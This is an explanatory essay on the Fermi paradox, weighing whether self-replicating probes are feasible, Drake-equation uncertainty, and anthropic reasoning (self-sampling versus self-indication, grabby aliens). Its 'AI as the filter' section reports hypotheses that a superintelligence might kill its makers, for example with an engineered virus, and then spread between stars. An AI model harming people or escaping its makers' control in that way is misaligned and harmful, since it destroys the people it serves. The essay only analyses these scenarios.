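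If replicators are easy to build, that removes one candidate for the filter, and the remaining steps would have to be harder. Suppose the silence requires all but one in 10 billion promising planets to fail at some point. If 99 per cent of civilisations could not build a replicator, the other steps would need to stop all but one in 100 million. If any competent civilisation could build one, the other steps would need to stop all but one in 10 billion.

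The filter must also act before the probes leave. As Ellery points out, probes keep spreading as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail, whatever happens to the civilisation that sent them. A disaster that reliably destroyed civilisations a thousand years after launch would not explain the silence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue that finding life elsewhere would be bad news. As *Fermi and Lotka* summarises it, if explorers found primitive or extinct life on Mars and still saw no advanced civilisations, the early steps would look easier, and the filter would be more likely to lie later. A working replicator would instead raise suspicion of both the steps before it and whatever might stop a civilisation from using it.

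### Ellery's Copernican argument

Ellery presents the dispute between Carl Sagan and Tipler in the early 1980s as a clash between two principles. Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, which holds that humans are not special, and inferred that other intelligent beings must exist. Tipler relied on Occam's razor, the rule that one should not assume more than the facts require, and inferred that they do not.

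*Self-replicating probes are imminent* uses Sagan's principle to argue for Tipler's conclusion. If humans are typical, any other technological species would also have built self-replicating machines, but nobody has found a sign of them. Ellery adds that such a species would eventually have had a reason to leave home as its star aged.

The conclusion that humans are alone contradicts the starting assumption that they are typical, since a species alone in its galaxy is hardly typical. The contradiction shows that at least one of three claims is false: that others exist, that they would have built and sent probes, or that we would have noticed. It doesn't make the argument invalid. Ellery rejects the first claim, but the Copernican principle doesn't require this choice. Annis used the same principle to reject the idea that humans are alone, and concluded instead that civilisations are young.

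Ellery argues that we would have noticed self-replicating probes because such machines have to be fairly large and would be hard to conceal. But he concedes that nobody has mapped the Solar System well enough to exclude undetected probes. His paper is therefore a better argument that probes are feasible than that nobody has sent any.

### Why an empty galaxy might not be surprising

The example above started with even odds that the galaxy is empty. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that what scientists know justifies roughly that figure. They examined the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

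A simplified case in the paper shows how misleading this can be. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star, and each could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion per star. Among 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few of the factors are often small enough together to make civilisations extremely rare.

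Sandberg and colleagues then applied this method to the real equation. They drew values for each factor at random from published estimates and found a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one civilisation per galaxy like ours. Their own ranges gave a 52 per cent chance. With those ranges, the median number of civilisations was 0.32, but the average was 27 million because a few very optimistic combinations dominated it.

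Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life. Nobody knows how often chemistry produces it, and Sandberg and colleagues allowed the rate to vary over hundreds of powers of ten. That range is the most debatable choice in the paper, because it reflects ignorance rather than measurement. Even with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, the chance of fewer than one civilisation was still 41 per cent.

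They then updated the 52 per cent on different kinds of silence.

| Evidence | Chance of being alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| No civilisation found among 1,000 stars | 53% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% |
| No galaxy found whose civilisation uses most of its starlight | 66% |
| No civilisation has ever settled near us | 99.6% |

Failed searches for radio signals barely change the estimated probability that we are alone in the galaxy, but the lack of settlement raises it greatly. That increase depends on the assumption that somebody would have reached us if anyone had existed. Sandberg and colleagues note that a systematic obstacle, such as settlement being technically impossible, would bring the estimate back towards 52 per cent.

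A rough version of their calculation shows how much the feasibility of replicators matters. Raising the probability that we are alone from 52 to 99.6 per cent requires the lack of settlement to be about 230 times as likely if we are alone as if we are not. If there is an even chance that nobody can travel between stars and build there, the lack of settlement is only about twice as likely if we are alone, and the probability that we are alone is 68 per cent. If that chance is one in ten, the probability is 91 per cent. A proven replicator would therefore remove one of the main reasons to doubt the largest figure in the table. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) raises the possibility of probes that can cross between galaxies. Such probes would make the silence even stronger evidence that we are alone, because those launched from other galaxies could also have reached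 us.

The calculation also suggests that the filter lies at the origin of life. The lack of settlement lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of about 10³⁷, but leaves the median lifetime of a civilisation at about a million years. The silence mostly changes the estimate that was most uncertain to begin with. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it offers only very weak evidence that humans will soon die out.

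They name two things that would overturn this conclusion. Scientists might reduce the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten, and finding independent life nearby could help. Or the later steps might turn out to be radically uncertain too. AI is a possible reason for that, but only if one takes seriously the possibility that just one in many millions of civilisations survives it, rather than merely being unsure whether half do.

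### AI as the filter

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI could end nearly every civilisation. He reasoned that AI advances much faster than space travel because AI research is mostly computation, while settling other planets requires energy, better materials and ways to survive in hostile places. Civilisations would therefore develop superintelligence while still living on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus.

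Garrett estimated that a technical civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation gives the number of civilisations as about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, so only one or two would exist in the galaxy at once. Radio astronomers would probably have missed them.

If AI kills the civilisations that build it, that explains why we hear no signals, but it explains the absence of probes only if the AI dies too. An AI that survived could itself spread between the stars, and Garrett acknowledges that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to doing so. He treats the lack of any sign of one as further evidence of a filter, but an AI that killed its makers and then expanded would not be a filter.

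In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton replies to Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who had suggested that machine intelligences might not expand because natural selection would not shape them. Walton thinks it contrived to suppose that an AI aggressive enough to destroy its makers would always stay at home. He also doubts that machines could escape natural selection, because messages limited to the speed of light could not keep copies across the galaxy identical. He sees two plausible explanations for the silence. Either the arrival of superintelligence destroys the machines along with their makers, or humans are the first in the galaxy to get this far.

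Walton's objection is persuasive against an AI that kills deliberately and can look after itself, but it is weaker against accidents. Garrett notes that a nuclear war could destroy the computers as well as the people. An AI could also attack before machines can sustain themselves without people, then break down for lack of spare parts. Similarly, one reader suggested that an AI could be clever enough to destroy its makers but make too many mistakes to survive in unfamiliar conditions.

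If replicators are easy to build, there is less time for such accidents. The early chain of forecasts allows about nine years between AGI and an interstellar launch, and the late chain allows 200. If the danger is the same every year, stopping all but one civilisation in a thousand requires a 54 per cent chance of destruction each year for nine years, or 3.4 per cent a year for 200. An AI that could soon build self-replicating factories would also stop depending on people sooner. Easy replication therefore makes a filter between AGI and launch harder to believe in, unless AI causes the disaster almost at once.

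### Whether a surviving AI would spread

An AI might survive and still choose not to expand. According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in May 2026 that civilisations will become too complex for their members to manage and will delegate major decisions to AI. If the main motives for spreading through the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would see no point in it.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts Popov's view of human motives but denies that rationality rules out expansion. Rational choices depend on goals, and an AI that valued survival or knowledge would want backups around other stars. Ivliev expresses this as a condition:

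chance of catastrophe × value of surviving it > cost of the backups

Launching the probes would take very little energy. Accelerating Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of light speed takes about as much energy as people now use in two and a half seconds. Sending one to each of 10,000 stars within 100 light years would take as much as people use in seven hours, before losses.

But the condition leaves out the chance that the backup fails and the harm it might do. Nobody knows whether a 10-kilogram probe could rebuild anything at another star, and faulty copies might multiply or a distant colony might become a rival. The benefit should be multiplied by the chance that the backup works, and the expected harm added to the cost, so cheap launches alone don't make expansion rational for everyone.

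Ivliev's argument holds even if only a few civilisations expand, whereas Popov's explanation requires every AI in the galaxy's history to reach the same conclusion. That is a strong claim to base on an argument about human motives.

Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet, with small probes that sleep for long periods and avoid living worlds. He infers from the lack of artefacts that no old civilisation within reach of the Solar System ever managed to run industry in space without help. He estimates that humans are roughly 50 to 200 years from that point, and suggests that reaching it safely may be the rare step.

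The two halves of Ivliev's argument weaken each other, because the quieter the expansion, the less the absence of artefacts counts against it. In the example with even odds, a 90 per cent chance of missing the probes left the probability of many civilisations at 47 per cent even after replicators proved feasible. Ivliev recognises that probes might be present but below our detection limits. He calls the absence of old civilisations the cleaner explanation because it does not require every civilisation to stay hidden. That is a fair reason to prefer it if there have been many civilisations, but not if there have been only two or three.

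If humans pass Ivliev's threshold within a few decades, his suggestion that it is hard to reach will look less plausible. The rare step would then more likely be an earlier one, such as the origin of life.

Other writers expect surviving machines to be everywhere and explain the silence differently. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) simulated the Drake equation and found that artificial intelligence came to characterise the Milky Way in most runs. The paper suggests that such machines would spread far faster than the species that made them and would probably ignore us, since we are neither a threat nor a resource. Their indifference would explain why none has contacted us, but not why we have noticed no mines or factories if they have spread throughout the galaxy.

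Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, proposed that civilisations may last a very long time but become undetectable soon after they develop advanced AI. His detection window is the time in which a technology goes from barely detectable to obsolete:

detection window = ln(total improvement) ÷ growth rate

He assumed that a technology improves about a millionfold while it is detectable. If its capability doubles every 25 years, we could detect it for about 500 years. If it doubles every five years, the window shrinks to about 100 years, and if it doubles every year, to about 20. Human radio traffic has already moved from a few powerful transmitters to billions of weak ones within 50 years.

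If a civilisation can be detected by radio for only 100 to 200 years, the galaxy should contain one or two detectable civilisations, the same number Garrett derived a year earlier by assuming that civilisations destroy themselves. We therefore cannot tell from radio silence whether civilisations died out or changed technology.

The detection window does not apply in the same way to self-replicating probes. An abandoned factory on the Moon would remain visible for tens of millions of years, even if its makers stopped using radio within decades. Garrett's argument explains the absence of probes only if the probes also soon switch to technology we cannot recognise and the earlier models leave nothing behind.

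### A forecast, a prototype and a launched probe

News about replicators changes the probabilities in the example only by changing the chance that probes are feasible. The next table returns to the first version of the example, in which the silence left feasible probes and many civilisations each with a probability of 34 per cent. The likelihood ratios are illustrative, and each is the probability of the news if probes are feasible divided by its probability if they are not.

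| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probes feasible | Many civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The silence alone | 1 | 34% | 34% |
| A forecast that replicators will come soon | 2 | 51% | 27% |
| A lunar factory that copies itself but imports its chips | 10 | 84% | 12% |
| A lunar factory that makes every part of its copies | 100 | 98% | 6% |

Even a confident forecast does not prove what is physically possible. It is evidence only to the extent that the forecaster has good reasons for it. If several forecasters rely on the same estimate of AI progress, their agreement should count about as much as one forecast.

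Ellery's printed motor shows only that a machine can print most of a motor. A factory that turned lunar soil into a complete working copy of itself, chips included, would show that a system of furnaces, motors and chips can reach full closure. It would not prove that a version light enough to send to another star could stop there, or that anyone else would build one.

Launching a probe would prove that at least one civilisation was able and willing to do so, but not that the probe works. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take about 43 years to reach the nearest star, and news of its arrival would take four more years to reach Earth. Only a working copy of itself, built there, would confirm Tipler's first premise, that such a spacecraft is possible.

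A launch would still be strong evidence against the idea that all civilisations stop before launching probes, which had a probability of 16 per cent once probes had proved feasible. A single launch would refute the strict version, since humans would not have stopped. A looser version, in which one civilisation in a thousand launches, would remain possible. But if humans had an even chance of launching under the other explanations, a launch would be 500 times less likely under the looser version, and its probability would fall from 16 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. Some people would discount this evidence because, if AI kills nearly everyone, only the rare survivors can record a launch.

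## How our own existence limits what the silence can show

If a runaway replicator had taken the asteroid belt apart a billion years ago, it would probably have taken the Earth apart too, and nobody would be here to observe it. We would therefore expect to find the belt intact however often replicators have consumed other planetary systems. This is an observer selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some conditions allow observers to exist.

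Since we exist, no replicator that prevents later civilisations can have reached the Earth, but such replicators may be launched more often than the intact asteroid belt implies. The limit of 0.6 launches per billion years, which is based on the belt, assumes that people could have existed to find it missing. If they could not, launches might be common across the universe, and we might live in a place that no probe has reached yet.

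### A thousand galaxies

Suppose two universes are equally likely, each with 1,000 galaxies. In the quiet universe, nobody has launched a replicator. In the busy universe, replicators have filled 990 galaxies. Every unfilled galaxy has one civilisation at humanity's stage, and the filled ones have none. We find that our galaxy is unfilled.

An outsider who picked a galaxy at random and found it unfilled would have strong evidence for the quiet universe. But we could only have arisen in an unfilled galaxy, so ours is not a random sample. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning about such cases.

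- The self-sampling assumption is to reason as if one were a random member of the observers who actually exist.
- The self-indication assumption is to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number.

Katja Grace illustrates self-indication with a coin toss in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010). A fair coin decides whether one person (tails) or two people (heads) come into existence. Under self-indication, someone who knows only this and that they exist should think heads twice as likely as tails, while under self-sampling the two remain equally likely.

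| Method | Quiet universe | Busy universe | Probability of the quiet universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random galaxy: chance that it is unfilled | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Self-sampling: share of observers in unfilled galaxies | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Self-indication: number of observers in unfilled galaxies | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

Self-indication gives the same answer here as reasoning from a random galaxy only because civilisations arise equally often in both universes. If each unfilled galaxy in the busy universe had 100 civilisations instead of one, both universes would have 1,000 observers like us, and each universe would have a probability of 50 per cent. This is plausible, because more civilisations would mean more launches.

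Under self-sampling, the silence stops being evidence only if nearly every arrival of replicators prevents later civilisations. If a tenth of the filled galaxies still had a civilisation, 99 of the 109 civilisations in the busy universe would know that replicators had arrived. Finding none would then raise the probability of the quiet universe to 92 per cent. Probes that leave living planets alone would leave people free to discover them, so the selection effect does little to explain why we haven't found any.

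Self-sampling has an awkward consequence, the doomsday argument. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random person is 1,000 times as likely to be among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, so self-sampling favours early extinction. The result also depends on which beings count as observers (the reference class), and there is no agreed way to choose them.

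Self-indication avoids the doomsday argument but leads to the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. If two physical theories fit the data equally well and one implies a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher who accepts self-indication is almost certain of that theory before anyone runs an experiment. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends self-indication by arguing that every other view must accept the doomsday argument. The dispute is unresolved, and some conclusions depend on it.

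### Filling the universe

Replicators from other galaxies could also have reached us if they can survive the journey. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take about 25 million years to reach us from the Andromeda galaxy. It would have to keep working for roughly 500,000 times as long as Voyager 1 has been in flight, and nobody knows whether a machine could do that.

Kipping models the spread between galaxies with three quantities: the rate at which each galaxy launches replicators, the speed of the expansion front, and the earliest date at which anyone could launch. Each launch fills its own galaxy at once, and a front then spreads in every direction and fills all the galaxies it reaches. The share of galaxies that replicators have filled by now is

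filled fraction = 1 − e^(−x)

where x is the number of launches that would, on average, have reached a given galaxy. It has two parts:

x = λT + λn × (the volume each front has covered, summed over all launch dates)

Here λ is the launch rate per galaxy, T is the time since launches became possible, and n is the number of galaxies per unit volume. The first part covers launches from the galaxy itself, and the second covers fronts from elsewhere.

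A rough calculation shows why so few launches are enough. A front that set out 9.3 billion years ago at a tenth of light speed has travelled 930 million light years, and a sphere of that radius contains about 970,000 galaxies at Kipping's density. Later fronts have reached fewer galaxies, so at a steady launch rate the average is a quarter of that, or about 240,000. Because the universe has been expanding, galaxies used to be closer together and early fronts reached more of them, which raises the average to about 700,000. If one galaxy in a million has launched, x is about 0.7, and replicators have filled half the universe.

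That result assumes launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the time Earth took to produce a technological species. If they became possible only after 7.3 billion years, one galaxy in 240,000 must have launched to fill half the universe. Near the speed of light, each front covers about a thousand times the volume, so one galaxy in a billion is enough.

If we took our unfilled galaxy at face value, we could then be 95 per cent confident that x is below 3. For machines travelling at a tenth of light speed, this would mean that fewer than one galaxy in 230,000 has ever launched them, a limit more than a million times stricter than the one from the Milky Way's own history.

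Kipping compares the tiny launch rate this requires to physical constants that seem finely tuned for life. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, over much of the range that Sandberg and colleagues allowed for the origin of life, there would be almost no civilisations even without any tuning. A rate that left the universe about half filled would be more of a coincidence, because ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of it and a tenth as many would fill 7 per cent.

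### Two readings of an unfilled galaxy

Under self-sampling, if we treat ourselves as a random draw from all civilisations at our stage, the model gives almost no information about the launch rate. Kipping notes that even if replicators have filled 99.9 per cent of an infinite universe, some regions remain unfilled, and every civilisation at our stage lives in one of them.

Self-indication gives a definite answer because a higher launch rate has two opposite effects. If a fixed share of civilisations launch, a higher rate implies that more civilisations arise, but it also leaves fewer places for new ones. The number of observers like us is proportional to x × e^(−x), which is largest when x is 1 and replicators have filled 63 per cent of the universe. The table applies this to fronts moving at a tenth of light speed.

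| Galaxies that have launched | Universe filled | Observers like us, compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.7% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 7% | 18% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 94% |
| 1 in 690,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 2% |

The peak at 63 per cent is an uncertain estimate. If every power of ten for the launch rate was equally likely beforehand, then weighting by the number of observers makes every filled fraction of the universe equally likely. That gives a 10 per cent chance that replicators have filled less than a tenth of the universe, and the same chance that they have filled more than nine-tenths. The strict upper limit on launches still holds, but a universe with almost no launches becomes improbable.

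The peak also depends on why the launch rate is uncertain. Kipping assumes that the rate rises and falls with the number of civilisations. If we knew how many civilisations arise but not how many of them launch, extra launches would remove observers without adding any, and self-indication would favour a universe with no launches.

### Whether we would see them coming

Kipping's model is a simplified version of one by the physicist S. Jay Olson. In Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, expanding civilisations grow like the bubbles in a change of phase, appearing at random and spreading until they merge. Olson also allows a delay between the first probes' arrival and any change that a distant astronomer could see. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the warning that light gives us is

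warning time = distance ÷ front speed − distance ÷ light speed − delay

If a front set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years' warning, less the delay. At 99 per cent of light speed, we would have about 10 million years' warning, or none if the delay were longer than that.

Olson later calculated how likely we are to see such a civilisation in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). At half the speed of light, probes could have reached us from only an eighth of the volume from which light could. We know that nobody in that eighth launched early enough to reach us, but the other seven-eighths may contain visible civilisations whose probes have not yet arrived. If we assume little about the launch rate beforehand, self-indication makes the expected number of visible civilisations c³/v³ − 1 and the chance of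 at least one 1 − v³/c³, where v is the front's speed and c is the speed of light.

| Front speed (share of light speed) | Expected number visible | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 7 | 88% |
| 80% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 3% |

Astronomers could test these predictions, unlike most claims about the silence. If a thorough survey of distant galaxies found nothing, the fronts might be very fast, or expanding civilisations might be hard to see. Self-indication, which Olson calls the weakest link in the argument, might also be the wrong rule.

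Self-indication also lowers the probability humans should give to their own expansion between galaxies, because rare or slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. Let q be the share of such civilisations that go on to expand between galaxies. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, show that self-indication divides the relative probability of each value of q by q, and that of each front speed by the cube of the speed. Someone who thought q equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent should become 98 per cent sure that it is 1 per cent. Similarly, the odds of a front speed of 10 per cent of light speed, against one of 90 per cent, rise 729-fold.

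A survey that found no expanding civilisations would partly reverse the shift towards low speeds, and the shift towards low values of q would partly reverse if humans developed the technology to expand.

### Grabby aliens

The best-known model of this kind starts from a different puzzle, why humans appeared so early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent others from arising there.

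Their model assumes that intelligence requires several "hard steps", evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most stars outlive the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, so nearly all civilisations should arise in the far future around small, long-lived stars.

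Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the Earth's history. If a planet completes n hard steps in time, they divide its habitable period into n + 1 intervals of equal average length. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, and life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four. They take six as a middle value.

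If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises in empty space must do so before then, which would explain why we appeared so early. Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is typical of the dates when grabby civilisations begin. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that our descendants would meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so most of those close enough to see would already have arrived here and prevented us from existing.

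The model also implies that the more common other civilisations are, the less likely ours is to become grabby. With six steps, we should expect even one earlier civilisation in the Milky Way only if fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 ever becomes grabby. To expect one that is active now, the fraction must be below one in 10 million, even if each civilisation lasts a million years.

The hard steps are the most disputed premise. Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the idea that some had occurred, but Kipping cites a 2025 paper by Daniel Mills and others that challenges it forcefully. A long wait need not mean that a step was improbable. Large animals, for example, need oxygen, which the air lacked for most of the Earth's history, so they may have been unable to evolve until the planet changed. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that waits of that kind would lower n. If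 n is small and planets around long-lived stars are poor homes for life, humans are not surprisingly early, and no deadline is needed to explain our timing. Fast, unseen fronts would remain possible, but the argument for them would lose its main evidence.

The other weak point is that our early date has two possible explanations. There may be a coming deadline after which new civilisations can't appear, or civilisations may rarely arise around long-lived stars. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, considered both and found that the result reverses depending on whether one assumes self-sampling or self-indication. Under self-sampling, there is about an 85 per cent chance that no grabby civilisation lies anywhere humans could ever reach, unless one is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Under self-indication, there are almost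 certainly many grabby civilisations within reach.

### Grace's argument for a filter ahead

The self-indication assumption blocks the doomsday argument, but Grace showed that it leads to a different prediction of doom. Each version of her example has three planets, exactly one of which colonises space, and the Great Filter lies at a different point in each.

| Filter | Planets that reach life | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that colonise space |
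|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between life and intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Between our stage and colonisation | 3 | 3 | 1 |

We know we are at the middle stage. Five planets reach it across the three versions, and three of them are in the version with the filter ahead, so self-indication gives that version a probability of 60 per cent. With a billion planets instead of three, the probability would be almost 100 per cent. Robin Hanson, who had used self-indication to reject the doomsday argument, accepted the result in *Very Bad News* on Overcoming Bias and sharply raised his estimate of the risk of extinction.

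If replicators prove easy to build, Grace's argument overturns what the silence seems to show. The example with three explanations of the silence illustrates this if we now assume that arriving probes always prevent new civilisations, and that "many" civilisations means a thousand times as many as "few".

| Explanation, once probes prove feasible | Ignoring the selection effect | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
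|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no other civilisations | 81% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Many, and some launch | 3% | 40% | 17% |
| Many, and all stop before launching | 16% | 10% | 83% |

Self-sampling leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, because everyone at our stage sees silence whichever explanation is true. Under self-indication, the most probable explanation is that something stops every civilisation from launching probes. If humans then launched a probe, that would refute this explanation, and the probability that many civilisations exist and some launch probes would rise to 98 per cent under self-indication, 44 per cent under self-sampling and 4 per cent without either.

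Grace's argument raises the probability only of filters that stop expansion. An AI that killed its makers and then spread would not be such a filter, so self-indication does not make that disaster more likely.

People who accept self-indication have two main ways to resist the conclusion. One is to argue that an advanced civilisation might run simulations containing far more people in our situation than ever lived on planets. Self-indication then favours universes where some civilisations do expand and run them, and Cook found that including simulations removes the prediction of doom. This requires believing that we are probably simulated, and one critic pointed out that a short-lived simulation is also a form of doom.

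The other reply is that the self-indication assumption favours an infinite universe over a finite one, and an infinite universe contains infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether they are common or rare. Counting observers then gives no reason to think such civilisations are common, so the argument for a late filter fails. But comparing proportions of observers instead of numbers means returning to the self-sampling assumption, which leads to the doomsday argument.

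Grace thinks we need not settle the dispute between the rules first. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis, argues that self-sampling, self-indication and a third principle that usually agrees with self-indication all raise the probability of large filters ahead. For self-sampling, this holds if the reference class includes people who come after those filters, because our position is more typical if fewer people come later. The abstract of the thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010), is more cautious and notes that self-sampling gives different results with some parameters. Self-sampling does not raise the probability if the reference class contains only civilisations at our stage, as in the table.

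### Conclusions that survive the dispute

If arriving replicators prevent later civilisations, the silence is weaker evidence that we are alone than a simple calculation suggests. In the example, the probability of an empty galaxy falls from 81 per cent to 50 per cent under the self-sampling assumption, and to almost zero under the self-indication assumption. Our survival alone therefore cannot support Tipler's inference that no other civilisations exist because no probes are here.

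Both also allow for a front that is on its way from another galaxy. A front moving near the speed of light arrives so soon after its own light that an empty sky is weak evidence against it. Cook's results show that whether such fronts are likely depends on the assumptions.

The prediction that a filter lies ahead of us has less support. It follows from the self-indication assumption, if we set aside simulations and infinite universes, and from some versions of the self-sampling assumption. It is a reason to take future dangers somewhat more seriously, but a poor basis for estimating them precisely.

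The dispute between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions matters little for evidence about probes that would have left us alive. If two hypotheses imply the same number of civilisations, and the probes never prevent new ones from arising, both assumptions give the ordinary likelihood ratio. Searching the Moon or the Kuiper belt for dormant machines is a test of this kind, because people could exist to search whether or not the machines were there.
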